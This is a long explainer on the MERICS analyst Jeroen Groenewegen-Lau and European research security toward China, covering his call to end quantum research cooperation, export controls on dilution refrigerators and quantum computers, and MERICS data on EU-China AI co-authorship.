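# Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau on research security and European science cooperation with China

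## Who is Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, and what problem does he see in research ties with China?

Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau analyses Chinese science and technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. He advises European policymakers on which scientific and industrial ties with China to keep, limit or end. He is concerned that the Chinese state steers research and industry towards national power and self-reliance, so a European laboratory or company working with a Chinese partner may serve goals it never agreed to.

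Groenewegen-Lau came to the subject through Chinese language and culture. He has a master's degree in the languages and cultures of China from Leiden University and wrote his doctoral dissertation on Chinese popular music, according to a biography published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress, when he testified on biotechnology in June 2025. He spent more than ten years in China. In 2017 he set up the education, science and innovation section at China Policy, a research and advisory firm in Beijing, and he led it until December 2020. At MERICS he became head of the science, technology and innovation programme. By the summer of 2026, MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page listed him as lead analyst, with research collaboration and technology transfer among his subjects. Rebecca Arcesati and Antonia Hmaidi now lead the programme,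 and they and Wendy Chang write most of the institute's work on AI.

He relies mostly on close reading of Chinese policy documents and commentaries, along with interviews, surveys and expert meetings. This method is better for studying what the Chinese government intends than what happens inside Chinese laboratories, about which the government publishes less than it used to.

### Who pays for the work

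According to MERICS's *Governance* page, the German foundation Stiftung Mercator is the institute's sole shareholder and supplied 52.6 percent of its funding in 2024, when its budget was just under €4 million. The German government decided that year to add €500,000 annually. Several German ministries, the European Commission and the British government also pay for projects, and 56 member organisations, 24 of them private, contributed about €240,000 in total.

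The German research ministry funded both of his main policy reports. It funds the China Tech Observatory, the three-year project under which MERICS (2024) published the quantum report he wrote with Hmaidi. It also funded the series that ended with Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter's (2025) study of company research, *The Trade-offs of Innovating in China in Times of Global Technology Rivalry*. MERICS's entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) puts the ministry's payments for 2025 at a modest €160,001 to €170,000. They covered three projects, on company innovation in China, China's progress in critical technologies, and how China uses civilian research for its military, including Europe's contribution to that. European research money also supported *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, a paper that Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau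 and Zenglein (2026) wrote for the VIVES series of the Belgian university KU Leuven.

Under its own rules, MERICS refuses money from anyone who seeks to control the direction, content or findings of its research, keeps sole editorial control, and does not lobby on specific legislation. These rules cover findings better than they cover the choice of subject, because a ministry that pays for a study of how European research reaches the Chinese military has already decided that the question is worth studying. An official of the German Foreign Office, which provides the government's annual grant, also sits on the MERICS advisory board. Some of the governments Groenewegen-Lau advises also pay his institute, but none of this shows that a funder has shaped any of his conclusions.

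### A case from Copenhagen and the terms of the debate

In January 2020 the journal *Zoological Research* published a monkey study of drugs that might protect the brain from lack of oxygen at high altitude. Its co-author Guojie Zhang was a professor at the University of Copenhagen and also worked for BGI, a genomics company in Shenzhen that funded dozens of researchers at the university. In November 2021 Needham and Jacobsen (2021) reported for Reuters that Zhang and a student he supervised had done the work with a laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, and that Zhang had not told the university about the link. The PLA stations troops on high plateaus and had made altitude-related brain damage a research priority.

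Zhang denied any military purpose, calling the work "just normal basic research" in a statement quoted in the Lise Meitner Research Group's *Return to Sender* (2023), a paper on scientists caught up in geopolitics. The University of Copenhagen (2021) defended him, saying that he had complied with the rules in force and that the published article openly named its co-authors. BioSpace's *Professor Under Fire for Undisclosed Chinese Military Ties* noted that the university did not require professors to report their co-authors. The case is therefore better evidence of a gap in the rules than of misconduct, since a European university could take part in research of interest to a foreign army without anyone there being required to ask about it.

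**Research security** aims to close such gaps by protecting research from unwanted transfer of knowledge, foreign interference and misuse. In the Netherlands it is usually called knowledge security. The altitude drugs are an example of **dual-use** research, which has both civilian and military uses, since mountaineers and soldiers could both take them. Governments keep lists of dual-use items, and exporters need a permit to send a listed item abroad. However, EU export rules exempt basic research and published findings, so they do little to restrict a paper like Zhang's.

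**Military-civil fusion** is the Chinese policy of using civilian science and industry for military ends, and the reverse. Schindowski and colleagues point out that China's 2016 national innovation strategy devotes a chapter to it. The strategy also treats foreign control of key technologies as a security threat. Beijing rejects criticism of the policy. In a Reuters report carried by The Fiji Times, a Chinese ministry called it customary international practice and said that the United States had effectively pursued it for more than a century. Armies elsewhere do draw on civilian science, but that does not help a European university much in deciding whether it wants to assist the Chinese military.

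In EU policy, **de-risking** means reducing risky dependencies on China and leaks of technology to it without cutting ties in general. **Economic security** is the wider framework under which the EU protects and promotes technologies and supply chains that matter to its security and seeks partners for them.

### How the Chinese state concentrates its resources

Groenewegen-Lau bases his view of research ties on an account of how Chinese innovation policy works. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, China developed nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles within a few years, although its split with the Soviet Union had cut it off from its main source of know-how. Since 2019 the leadership has called for a "new-style whole-of-nation system" inspired by that effort, which concentrates state money, laboratories and firms on strategic technologies. In March 2023 Xi Jinping set up a Central Science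 and Technology Commission to oversee it. In *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, a brief for MERICS and a University of California institute, Groenewegen-Lau (2024) argues that the system gives China an edge in some fields, but in fewer than the slogan implies.

He likens the system to China's Olympic programme. Athletes train and compete locally, the best advance through several rounds of national selection, and the state leaves daily management to trusted partners. Industry has no equivalent of a medal table, so officials look at exports. They consider firms that sell well abroad more deserving of support, partly because Beijing does not trust local data on how strong Chinese companies are. The government also lets foreign firms such as Apple and Tesla sell in China under controlled conditions and watches how well domestic rivals compete with them.

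The later paper by Schindowski and colleagues describes what the winners get. The state controls much of the country's capital, land, energy, raw materials and data, and firms compete for access in a kind of tournament where winning gives a firm access to several of these at once. Officials also match small suppliers with large firms, companies with research institutes, and Chinese firms with overseas partners. The state supports industries in stages. "Future industries" such as quantum computing are still close to the laboratory, and they become "emerging industries" once they have a product that sells. Older industries such as textiles then buy the new technology, which gives it a first market. The paper describes the policy's design but does not test whether the support causes the results.

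Groenewegen-Lau finds the system least convincing in how it chooses priorities. For 2006 to 2020, China had 16 "megaprojects", which roughly fit the expectation that Beijing would pick a handful of technologies and put someone in charge of each. They produced the BeiDou satellite navigation system, Huawei's 5G technology and the C919 airliner. China announced 15 more in its plan for 2016 to 2020 and added AI in 2017, but it never published the long-term plan for 2021 to 2035 that should contain the details. Three economists, Barry Naughton, Siwen Xiao and Yaosheng Xu, used public sources to piece together a list of around 50 priority technologies. Groenewegen-Lau thinks that is too many for China to concentrate its resources, and he finds no clear ranking among them in the data on funding, investment, publications or patents.

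He claims only that public information does not support the idea of a list, and an unpublished one could still exist. His own later work gives some reason to think that priorities may be clearer in some fields than the overall picture suggests. The quantum report that MERICS published ten months afterwards places quantum information second among the frontier fields in the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, behind AI and ahead of semiconductors, and describes the flagship projects as secretive and expensive.

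The other weakness he sees is China's long-standing difficulty in turning inventions into products that companies can make. China does well in early-stage research, where its universities produce a growing share of the world's most cited papers, and in mass production, where its factories scale up proven products. But Chinese firms avoid risky basic research and regard it as the state's job, while many academics feel little urgency about industry's needs. The government has tried to close the gap by publishing lists of technical problems for researchers to solve, pairing companies with universities, setting up more market-minded research institutes and giving inventors a larger share in their patents. Groenewegen-Lau calls the effort piecemeal and slow, because the state is tightening central control at the same time.

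He therefore thinks the whole-of-nation approach works best where China can emulate an established technology, as it did with atomic bombs, navigation satellites, space stations and high-speed rail. It may also suit machines for printing advanced chips. Solar panels, electric vehicles, telecommunications equipment and digital platforms owed much more to private entrepreneurs, and he expected the same to hold for AI. For him the real test was whether the system could spur such entrepreneurship, and in early 2024 he thought that unlikely. He still had doubts after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention a year later, and in April 2025 he published a comment titled "DeepSeek's success masks China's weakening innovation model".

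Other researchers agree with him about the direction of policy. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes a system that has become more centralised and more closely tied to security. IGCC (2025), the University of California institute that co-published his brief, finds that the leadership of Chinese science has almost returned to its Cold War form, with the Party in command. Neither finding settles whether centralisation produces better technology, the point on which he is most sceptical.

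### Why a foreign partner's knowledge is useful

Groenewegen-Lau writes that most of China's successes have some degree of foreign inspiration. Its internet giants began by adapting American models. Its makers of solar panels, batteries and drones built on ideas and components from elsewhere, often with the help of Chinese engineers who had returned from abroad. Chinese firms find it hardest to show that a new technology works. When they adopt a foreign technology, someone else has already done this, so they can go straight to what they do well. The state is also best at emulation, so it needs examples to follow.

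As Groenewegen-Lau reads it, Beijing's long-term plan is to stop depending on foreign technology, give foreign technology firms a limited role in the Chinese market and shield the economy from shocks abroad. People in the Chinese policy debate see the outside world mainly as a source of risk or a market for exports. He doubts that China will ever carry out this plan in full, but he advises Western governments, companies and universities to take it seriously and prepare their own de-risking strategies. He later applied the same reasoning to companies that do research in China.

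If Chinese industry makes poor use of what Chinese professors discover, it should also be slow to use what they discover with Europeans, so much academic cooperation would carry less risk than the whole-of-nation slogan implies. The risk is greatest in fields where laboratories already have close ties to state customers. Quantum technology is such a field, according to MERICS, because a handful of public institutes do the basic research and the first uses are military or security-related. It is also the field in which Groenewegen-Lau has called for Europe to end research cooperation with China.

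### What the EU had decided by 2024

European policy was moving step by step in the same direction while he wrote. *EU*, the chapter on Brussels in a country-by-country report, describes the earlier approach to China in science and technology as "largely unconditional openness" (Arcesati, 2026).

- **May 2021.** The EU adopted a strategy for international cooperation in research and innovation under the heading of "open strategic autonomy". Cooperation remained the aim, but the EU would weigh its own interests and security. Horizon Europe, its main research funding programme, could now exclude foreign partners in exceptional cases.
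- **September 2021.** The European Commission, the EU's executive, issued advice to help research institutions comply with export controls on dual-use items.
- **June 2023.** The Commission presented its economic security strategy. Groenewegen-Lau considers it more circumspect than the American approach, since it promises protection that is proportionate and precise.
- **October 2023.** The Commission named four critical technology areas for risk assessment: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. This opened a review, which it meant to complete in 2024, and restricted nothing by itself.
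- **May 2024.** The Council of the EU, in which national ministers meet, adopted a recommendation on research security. It asks governments to set up advice services for universities and asks funders to make sure that applicants consider the risks of a project.

The early steps did not satisfy his institute, MERICS. Its unsigned article *Recalibrating the EU's research and innovation engagement with China*, written soon after the Copenhagen story broke, criticised Europe for mostly reacting to events. It said European governments knew too little about Chinese science, their ministries and agencies coordinated loosely, and they had not agreed on where cooperation should stop. The article also rejected a general break with China because the country contributes too much to world science.

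The 2024 recommendation addresses part of that complaint by giving the member states a common approach. However, it is not binding, and it leaves decisions about particular projects largely to universities and national authorities. It is also deliberately neutral between countries, so a university should judge a Chinese partner by the same criteria as any other. Groenewegen-Lau's argument starts from how the Chinese state organises science, which a university applying neutral criteria would have to find out for itself.

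## Why does he want Europe to end quantum research with China?

Quantum technologies use the unusual behaviour of very small things, such as single particles of light. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 1 or 0, while a quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a combination of both. A group of qubits can therefore represent a huge number of possibilities at once. Reading them out gives only one result, so a quantum computer outperforms an ordinary one only on tasks where some method makes the right result likely. One such task is splitting very large numbers into their prime factors, and much of today's encryption is safe only because nobody can do this.

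**Quantum key distribution** lets two parties agree on a secret key by exchanging particles of light. Intercepting the particles disturbs them, which alerts the two parties. They then use the key to encrypt ordinary messages. GPPi (2025), a policy institute in Berlin, considers networks that use this method and very precise quantum sensors fairly close to substantial use. It expects quantum computers to take longer but to create major weaknesses in cybersecurity.

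### The argument of June 2024

On 9 May 2024 the US government added 37 Chinese organisations to its **Entity List**, which names foreign organisations that need a licence, usually refused, to receive US goods and technology. BIS, the US export control office, listed 22 of them for taking part in China's quantum programme and for buying, or trying to buy, American goods for it (*Commerce Adds 37 PRC Entities to Entity List*, 2024). These 22 included Origin Quantum, which makes quantum computers, and the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, the centre of the country's quantum research.

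A week later, Groenewegen-Lau responded in the MERICS newsletter *China Essentials* (2024) that the EU should clarify when and how European organisations could work with China on quantum technology, because otherwise they would be unable to resist American pressure to stop. He gave his own answer on 25 June in a comment on MERICS's *Research cooperation* page, "Europe must end its quantum technology research with China".

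Groenewegen-Lau's first reason is that quantum technologies could have such far-reaching military and security uses that Europe has to keep Chinese partners out of publicly funded projects. NATO had called the technologies "potentially revolutionary and disruptive" earlier that year. He adds that they are moving from the laboratory into practical use. Origin Quantum's computer Wukong had just joined China's national supercomputing network, and QuantumCTek, which sells quantum encryption, reported more than 700,000 users.

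The American listing gave him a reason to act quickly. Chinese laboratories on the list can no longer buy American components, so a European partner who supplies the missing parts takes on legal and political risks. His example is Micius, the Chinese satellite used for a well-known quantum-encrypted video conference between Beijing and Vienna. Some Europeans' partners in such work are now on an American blacklist.

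He takes nuclear science as his model, a field in which Europeans work with China on only a handful of experimental physics projects. He makes three demands:

- Public funders of quantum research should exclude Chinese partners. He names the EU's Quantum Flagship and the national programmes of Germany, France and the Netherlands.
- Every European country should put critical components of quantum computers on its dual-use list, as Spain, France and the UK had done.
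- Europe should be able to restrict exports to named companies and institutes that work against its interests, as the US can, because many components are too common for a dual-use list.

The funding demand is narrower than the comment's title suggests, because scientists could still talk to and publish with Chinese colleagues outside funded projects. But European quantum researchers depend almost entirely on public money, so the demand would affect most of the field.

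In his comment, Groenewegen-Lau makes a better case for caution than for urgency. He writes that the two Chinese companies have promised technologies that will soon give China a military edge, but also that applications will probably take a decade or more to make an impact. The American listing is not independent proof of military use either. Huber (2024) points out in *Technology Controls to Contain China's Quantum Ambitions Are Here* that earlier listings of Chinese quantum organisations cited direct military ties. The May 2024 rule refers only to the military uses the technology could have, and many of the 22 organisations publish their work in international journals. However, the US government did link some of them to China's nuclear programme or to shipments to Russia.

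### What the December 2024 study adds

Six months later, MERICS published the quantum study that Groenewegen-Lau wrote with Hmaidi. They put the Chinese government's quantum spending at about USD 15 billion, compared with a combined USD 12 billion pledged by the EU, Britain, Germany, France and the Netherlands.

These figures are rough. The authors mention a McKinsey estimate of USD 150 billion that they could not verify, but The Wire China (2025) quotes McKinsey's figure as 15.3 billion, so the larger number seems to have a misplaced decimal point. They also write that China spends four times as much as the US and accounts for more than half of public investment worldwide. If China spends 15 billion, the US a quarter of that and Europe 12 billion, China's share is just under half, even before counting Japan or Canada. China probably outspends Europe, but the study's numbers do not show a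 wide gap.

China's lead is clearest in quantum communication. It has a 12,000-kilometre network that includes two satellites, and neither Europe nor the US has anything close to it. Scientists from USTC founded QuantumCTek, which supplies the core equipment. The company depends on public clients and partners, including a large defence contractor, and had never made a profit when it went public in 2020. State-owned China Telecom has since bought a large stake. Signals on the ground need relay stations, which make the network less secure than an uninterrupted connection would be. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, credits China with 34 percent of the most cited research on quantum communication, the US with 17 percent and Germany with 7 percent. The US still leads in quantum computing.

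European universities helped build this lead. Pan Jianwei, the physicist at the centre of the Chinese programme, took his doctorate in Vienna under Anton Zeilinger, who later won a Nobel Prize. He then worked in Heidelberg and returned to China in 2008. A team from USTC and the University of Vienna developed Micius. Huber adds that many Chinese researchers worked under Pan in Heidelberg, then moved to USTC with the help of Chinese talent programmes and took their laboratory equipment.

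Pan's career is the best evidence for Groenewegen-Lau's position, because it shows how much expertise can leave Europe through ordinary academic exchange. But that exchange took place when China had far more to learn. Groenewegen-Lau and Hmaidi now write that many of the general principles are clear, that academics publish their research openly, and that most of the remaining problems are probably in engineering and funding. If they are right, Europe would withhold much less by ending joint research today than twenty years ago, and controls on equipment would matter more.

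Cooperation was already shrinking when he wrote. After 2017, the share of quantum papers co-authored with China rose in every European country studied, but it has fallen since 2020. By 2023 it was below 10 percent in the EU, according to MERICS's *Quantum* page. MERICS attributes the fall to political and security concerns, but the pandemic closed China's borders during the same years and may explain part of it.

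China has also become less open. Since 2020, companies there have needed government approval to export quantum encryption technology. Research institutions hold the passports of leading scientists, and Pan reportedly can no longer travel abroad.

At a MERICS roundtable with about 20 European researchers in summer 2024, many worried about China's progress and intentions and urged Europe to act. Others warned that rash restrictions by non-specialists would slow basic research and useful technologies with no military use. Some participants called Chinese quantum development a "black box". Huber has heard the same phrase from Western researchers and expects it to become more accurate as contacts end. That would be awkward for Groenewegen-Lau and Hmaidi, who also want Western countries to monitor China's progress more closely.

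### The case of the dilution refrigerators

Superconducting quantum computers are one of the leading designs, and most of them work only close to absolute zero. Dilution refrigerators keep them that cold. Bigger processors give off more heat, so they need more cooling power. British, Canadian and American rules require a permit to export systems that provide more than 600 microwatts of cooling at 0.1 kelvin, a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. Restricting these exports looked like a good way to put pressure on China, because Finnish, British and US firms held 70 percent of the world market.

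Restricting exports of such equipment proved harder in practice. The UK refused to let the British company Oxford Instruments export it, but in 2022 the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences bought three refrigerators from Bluefors in Finland instead, for RMB 18 million. The US issued its own restrictions only in September 2024, after five years of rumours, and Finland had still not finished its list when the study appeared. Groenewegen-Lau and Hmaidi found no evidence that exports continued into 2024.

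By then China was making its own refrigerators. In February 2024 QuantumCTek and a research centre in Anhui province announced factory production of a model that delivers 450 microwatts of cooling at 0.1 kelvin, three quarters of the control threshold. The centre was also developing a 1,000-microwatt model, which would be well above the threshold.

The Bluefors sale supports the demand for controls in every European country, since the British refusal only moved the order to Finland. It also shows that a long public debate gives China time to buy machines and build its own. Groenewegen-Lau and Hmaidi conclude that effective restrictions require technical and market expertise as well as strong alliances.

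Huber thinks such export controls are likely to backfire. In RUSI's *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain* (2025), he explains that Chinese suppliers used to have trouble persuading laboratories to choose unproven local products over established foreign ones. Once controls removed the foreign option, laboratories had to buy local products and help to improve them. His earlier article describes a Chinese company that switched to making amplifiers and offered research groups discounted samples, which they gladly tested in return. The objection fits Groenewegen-Lau's own view that Chinese industry has most trouble showing that a new technology works.

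The refrigerator example is inconclusive. Factory production in China began before the American restrictions, although Chinese planners had expected them since 2018. Huber accepts that controls slow China down for a while and that government support had laid the basis for a domestic supply chain years earlier. Some of his evidence comes from conversations in Hefei and from companies' claims about their own products. The value of a delay also depends largely on how soon quantum computers become useful. If that is still ten years away, slowing China by two or three years now may not gain Europe much.

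Controls on one component can also miss designs that don't use it. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Zhongqi Wuliang introduced a quantum computer that uses neutral atoms and fits into a standard server rack. The company presented it as a step away from bulky refrigeration.

### Is civilian use harder to verify than in nuclear energy?

Groenewegen-Lau and Hmaidi argue that governments can fairly easily keep material and technology for nuclear power out of weapons, but can hardly ensure that a quantum computer serves only benign purposes. The contrast is sound for a finished machine. Inspectors can count and measure nuclear material, and a bomb needs uranium enriched to a much higher level than most power stations use. The owner of a powerful quantum computer could switch from simulating a molecule to attacking encryption just by running a different program. Even Huber, who opposes broad controls,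 considers it nearly impossible to separate the two uses.

They make nuclear verification sound easier than it has been, though. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while international inspectors were checking the material it had declared. Governments can also check a quantum computer's physical limits. Its power depends largely on how many qubits it has and how often they make errors, so officials can restrict the most capable machines without knowing what the buyer will run on them.

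The difficulty of verification is therefore a good reason to control powerful machines, but a weaker reason to end all joint research in the field. A European can write a theoretical paper with a Chinese colleague without giving them such a machine.

The study also leaves out quantum sensing, although it describes this branch as the closest to military use. The reason given is that sensors make existing abilities more precise, whereas the other branches create new ones. The omission makes sense in a study of strategic surprises, but it makes the study less useful as support for a policy based on military risk. According to MERICS's timeline, the Chinese military said in January 2026 that it was testing more than ten quantum weapons, for purposes including navigation and air defence.

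The study is milder in tone than the June comment, but its proposals would not reopen the joint projects that he wanted to close. Groenewegen-Lau and Hmaidi still consider quantum communication and computing too sensitive to develop with authoritarian countries. They recommend science diplomacy, recalling that scientists collaborated on fundamental physics even during the Cold War. This diplomacy would start with both sides recognising each other's capabilities and accepting the limits of collaboration. They also think shared technical standards could help each side understand the other, and they want more European involvement in standards partly because China might otherwise dominate them.

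### A mistaken claim about military encryption

Early in the study, Groenewegen-Lau and Hmaidi write that in October 2024 Chinese researchers used a machine from the Canadian company D-Wave to break key components of AES, an encryption standard that armed forces use. This claim, which is based on a news site's report, is wrong.

The original paper, *Quantum Annealing Public Key Cryptographic Attack Algorithm Based on D-Wave Advantage* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), had appeared months earlier and concerns RSA, a different system that relies on the difficulty of finding prime factors. The researchers factored the 22-bit number 2,269,753. An ordinary computer can do this instantly by trying about 750 odd numbers. Real RSA keys usually have 2,048 bits, and ordinary computers have factored an 829-bit number, as HSToday's *No, Chinese Did Not Crack RSA With Quantum (Yet)* explains.

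The mention of AES seems to come from press reports about three other ciphers, PRESENT, GIFT-64 and RECTANGLE. These are academic designs for small devices and are little used, according to Kowatek's *The sad, bizarre tale of hype fanning fears modern cryptography was slain* (2024), a repost of an article by the journalist Dan Goodin. The security expert Schneier also rejected the story in *No, the Chinese Have Not Broken Modern Encryption Systems* (2024), two months before the MERICS study came out.

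The long-term threat to encryption comes from much larger machines of another kind, so it does not depend on this experiment. But the authors used the experiment as their example of continuous breakthroughs, and it made the danger look much closer than it was.

### What the EU has done since

The EU has largely met his demand for dual-use controls in every member state. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) took effect on 15 November 2025, some 17 months after his comment. An EU presentation, *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, shows that the new list covers quantum computers, based on their qubits and error rates, and their main components. It also covers refrigeration systems that provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours, so a sale like the one by Bluefors would now need a permit anywhere in the EU.

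Countries normally agree on such items in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control group. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the EU acted on its own because Russia has blocked updates there since 2022 and several EU members then wrote differing national lists. These talks and lists began before his comment, so there is little reason to credit him with the result. A newer EU list has applied since 20 November 2026, and the changes summarised in AEB's *Check your material master* include more chipmaking equipment but no new quantum items.

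Much academic quantum research is still exempt from controls on goods because it counts as basic research, done mainly to learn about fundamental principles. Those controls therefore cannot stop the research that he wanted funders to stop. Junusova and Hmaidi report in *Europe's research dilemma* that the Commission excluded Chinese research organisations from direct funding under Horizon Europe in February 2026. Yet these two MERICS colleagues, one of them his co-author on the quantum study, now recommend judging cooperation project by project. They argue that most Chinese research organisations have military or security ties, so checking the partner alone cannot distinguish a risky project from a harmless one. That also limits what a blacklist could achieve. The dual-use list covers types of goods, so it does not give the EU the power over named organisations that he asked for.

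He also argued that a clear position on the risks would help Europe compete. In July 2025 the Commission presented its Quantum Europe Strategy, which aims to make Europe a world leader by 2030, alongside the US and China. GPPi welcomed it but wanted more attention to security. Assessments from 2026 deal more with industry and partners. Bosticco (2026), writing for a Brussels research centre, finds that the EU lacks strategic principles for its quantum policy and needs to set priorities. CEPS (2026), another Brussels think tank, warns against dependence on suppliers such as the American chip company NVIDIA and advises Europe to work with Canada, South Korea, Singapore, Japan and India. The French institute Ifri (2026) considers it a serious mistake to wait until basic research turns into finished products.

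None of this contradicts Groenewegen-Lau, who has also called for more investment and for partnerships with like-minded countries. But if Europe's main problem is turning research into products, excluding Chinese partners will do little to solve it.

Chinese companies have kept growing under American restrictions. Origin Quantum raised nearly CNY 3 billion in 2026 at a valuation of CNY 21 billion, according to MERICS. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with a Shanghai investment firm, led by a Spanish entrepreneur, for a joint quantum computing centre in Málaga. Huber thinks a project like that could bring Europe useful knowledge. An EU export list does little to stop such a project, because it doesn't control what a Chinese company brings into Europe.

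## How far should limits reach in AI and other fields, and who should decide?

Groenewegen-Lau has published little about AI research with China. His June 2024 comment on quantum technology mentions AI only as a comparison, saying that Europe is better placed to profit from quantum technology than from digital technologies such as AI. He is not known to have recommended that Europe end, limit or continue joint AI research. His MERICS colleagues have studied that question in detail, and their conclusion is milder than his on quantum technology.

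His advice to researchers in other fields is more general. In *Controlling the innovation chain* (2023), Groenewegen-Lau and Laha describe how Beijing tries to align every step from basic research to a finished product. Their Science|Business article on the same subject, *Why China’s switch to an ‘innovation chain’ matters to research partners* (2023), gives the example of a state robotics laboratory in Shenyang. Evaluators rated it "good" in 2012 but found that its researchers had published too little in leading journals. By 2017 the laboratory reported 64 papers in such journals, and its rating rose to "outstanding". In 2020 the government told evaluators to give publications less weight and began to reward commercial use instead.

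A European scientist who works with such a laboratory to produce a joint paper may therefore have a partner under pressure to turn the result into a Chinese product. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha still expected China to remain an attractive partner, and they asked European researchers to be aware of the national effort behind Chinese science. Groenewegen-Lau demanded far more for quantum technology 16 months later.

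### How much AI research do Europe and China do together?

MERICS's main study of the subject is *AI entanglements*, which Rebecca Arcesati, Wendy Chang, Antonia Hmaidi and Kai von Carnap published in November 2023 with support from the German Foreign Office. They searched an open database and found 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author at an institution in China or Hong Kong and one in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland.

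The annual number of joint AI papers more than doubled between 2017 and 2021. They grew from about 5 to 10 percent of Europe's AI papers, but only from 6 to 8 percent of China's, because China's total output was growing faster. The joint share of China's papers would be much smaller if the study had counted papers in Chinese, which made up roughly 80 percent of China's AI papers in 2020.

British institutions took part in almost half of the joint papers and German ones in about 12 percent. The share of British AI papers with a co-author in China rose from 11 percent in 2017 to 21 percent in 2021. British partners contributed to only about 3 percent of China's English-language AI papers, so Britain would probably lose more than China from a sudden break. Many authors at European institutions appear to be Chinese citizens studying or doing research there.

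Most of this work begins with individual scientists, without a formal agreement between their universities. It is also concentrated in a few institutions. The Technical University of Munich has 1,348 joint papers, while 370 of the 527 German institutions in the data have fewer than ten. About half of the papers disclose their funding, and 80 percent of those name a Chinese funder, usually a government programme.

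Chinese institutions that the military controls or has close ties with took part in 16,386 of the papers, or 44 percent. They include the National University of Defense Technology, the army's leading university, and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", nominally civilian universities that supply the arms industry with research and staff. The figure reflects how Chinese science is organized more than how dangerous the cooperation is, because Europeans also worked with such universities on medical and environmental AI. It is also hard to decide which institutions to count. The study leaves Tsinghua University out of its risk assessment, although Tsinghua does important military AI research.

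To find riskier papers, the four authors combined keywords for military, cybersecurity and surveillance uses with Chinese institutions active in those areas. In 2022 a researcher at the German military's university in Munich published with the PLA Information Engineering University on extracting data from remote sensing images, a capability that automated targeting systems need. In 2021 a researcher at the University of Huddersfield helped propose a way of detecting "abnormal" behaviour in surveillance video, with Chinese co-authors whose university runs joint laboratories with the police ministry. The annex, MERICS (2023), adds a 2020 paper on identifying encrypted VPN traffic, written by a researcher in Tampere with partners including the same PLA university. These examples show what the research could be used for, but not whether the Chinese army or police ever used it.

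### Why is AI harder to fence off than quantum hardware?

A government that wants to slow a quantum programme can require permits for refrigerators and other rare equipment. The nearest equivalents in AI are advanced chips and the machines that make them. The rest of AI consists of methods, code, data and trained models, which are easy to copy. AI researchers often post their papers online before peer review, and they build on each other's free software. EU export controls on AI therefore mostly cover hardware.

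AI methods also have many uses. The same computer vision technique can help doctors recognise cancer cells and help police pick out the faces of an ethnic group. Officials can restrict a powerful quantum computer whatever its use, but they can hardly restrict a method that anyone can read about and program.

MERICS concludes that Europe would have to end all cooperation to prevent any leakage from civilian AI into military and police use, and that Chinese researchers could still read most European results. This is a good argument against a general ban on joint papers. It is a weaker argument against banning applied projects, because scientists who work together also learn things that never appear in the paper.

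EU export rules exempt basic research, but not all university research is basic. An export control officer at a European university, quoted in the study, said that scientists there routinely did "clearly dual-use" AI research with Chinese partners linked to the military or security services, and that most of it was not basic. A national authority had recently ordered the officer to stop a project with a Chinese defence university because the software had a potential military use, even though it was not on any control list. Governments can therefore stop individual AI projects if someone tells them in time.

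Europe also has more to learn from China in AI than it once did. In 1997 French and Chinese institutes founded LIAMA, a joint laboratory, partly to help Chinese scientists publish internationally. It last reported activities in 2019. By 2023 its Chinese host, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was a world leader in AI research and had extensive partnerships with the police. MERICS (2025) found that China was closing in on the US in AI models and applications. In the Ifri memo *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, Pajot (2025) describes DeepSeek's models as a significant optimisation of existing technology. Pajot thinks they should teach Europe that computing power isn't everything and that Europe can find its own path through open innovation.

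Much of this learning does not require a Chinese partner. Chinese companies publish many models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. MERICS reports that researchers already used Chinese models more than American ones in 2024. Europe would therefore lose less from limits on joint projects than it would in a closed field, although it cannot be sure that Chinese companies will stay so open.

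The 2023 study recommends that Europe invest in its own AI research and set up a body to advise scientists on Chinese partners. It also recommends that governments consider security checks on staff in sensitive fields and export controls on some specialised software and trained models, and that they impose a complete break only where the risks are prohibitive.

The study suggests that governments consider keeping students from universities linked to the military, the police or the intelligence service out of certain AI subjects. It also warns against blanket bans on institutions that do a lot of civilian research alongside defence work. This part of the advice is difficult to apply because many Chinese universities fit both descriptions.

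### Is it enough to check the partner?

In their 2026 comment, Junusova and Hmaidi try to solve this problem by examining each project as well as the institutions behind it. Their example is earth observation. Satellites that locate greenhouse gas emissions or monitor permafrost can also follow vehicles and ships, and Chinese companies reportedly sold images of Ukraine to Russia. Yet China is the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide and an increasingly important partner in climate research. In 2025 the EU launched BioClima, a project whose Chinese partners receive Chinese state funding.

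A rule against partners with military ties could end much of this work. Checking each project instead could let scientists compare emission data but stop them from jointly improving image resolution. It would also help when a partner's military ties aren't clear from its name, because more and more Chinese institutes conceal them.

The number of AI projects makes checking them very difficult. The 2023 data include about 6,000 joint papers a year, and a university may not hear of a collaboration that starts with an email between two scientists. A general learning method with no particular use yet is also harder for reviewers to judge than a project on video surveillance. Junusova and Hmaidi admit that the checks will be expensive and that universities with tight budgets won't welcome them. In practice, universities would have to sort projects roughly by field and partner and examine only the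 most sensitive ones closely.

### What should Europe know about Chinese science?

Such checks require knowledge of Chinese institutions that many European universities lack. *Sharpening Europe’s approach to engagement with China on science, technology and innovation*, a 2021 MERICS report by Arcesati, Hors and Schwaag Serger (not Groenewegen-Lau), urged Europe to catch up. Science|Business covered the report in January 2022.

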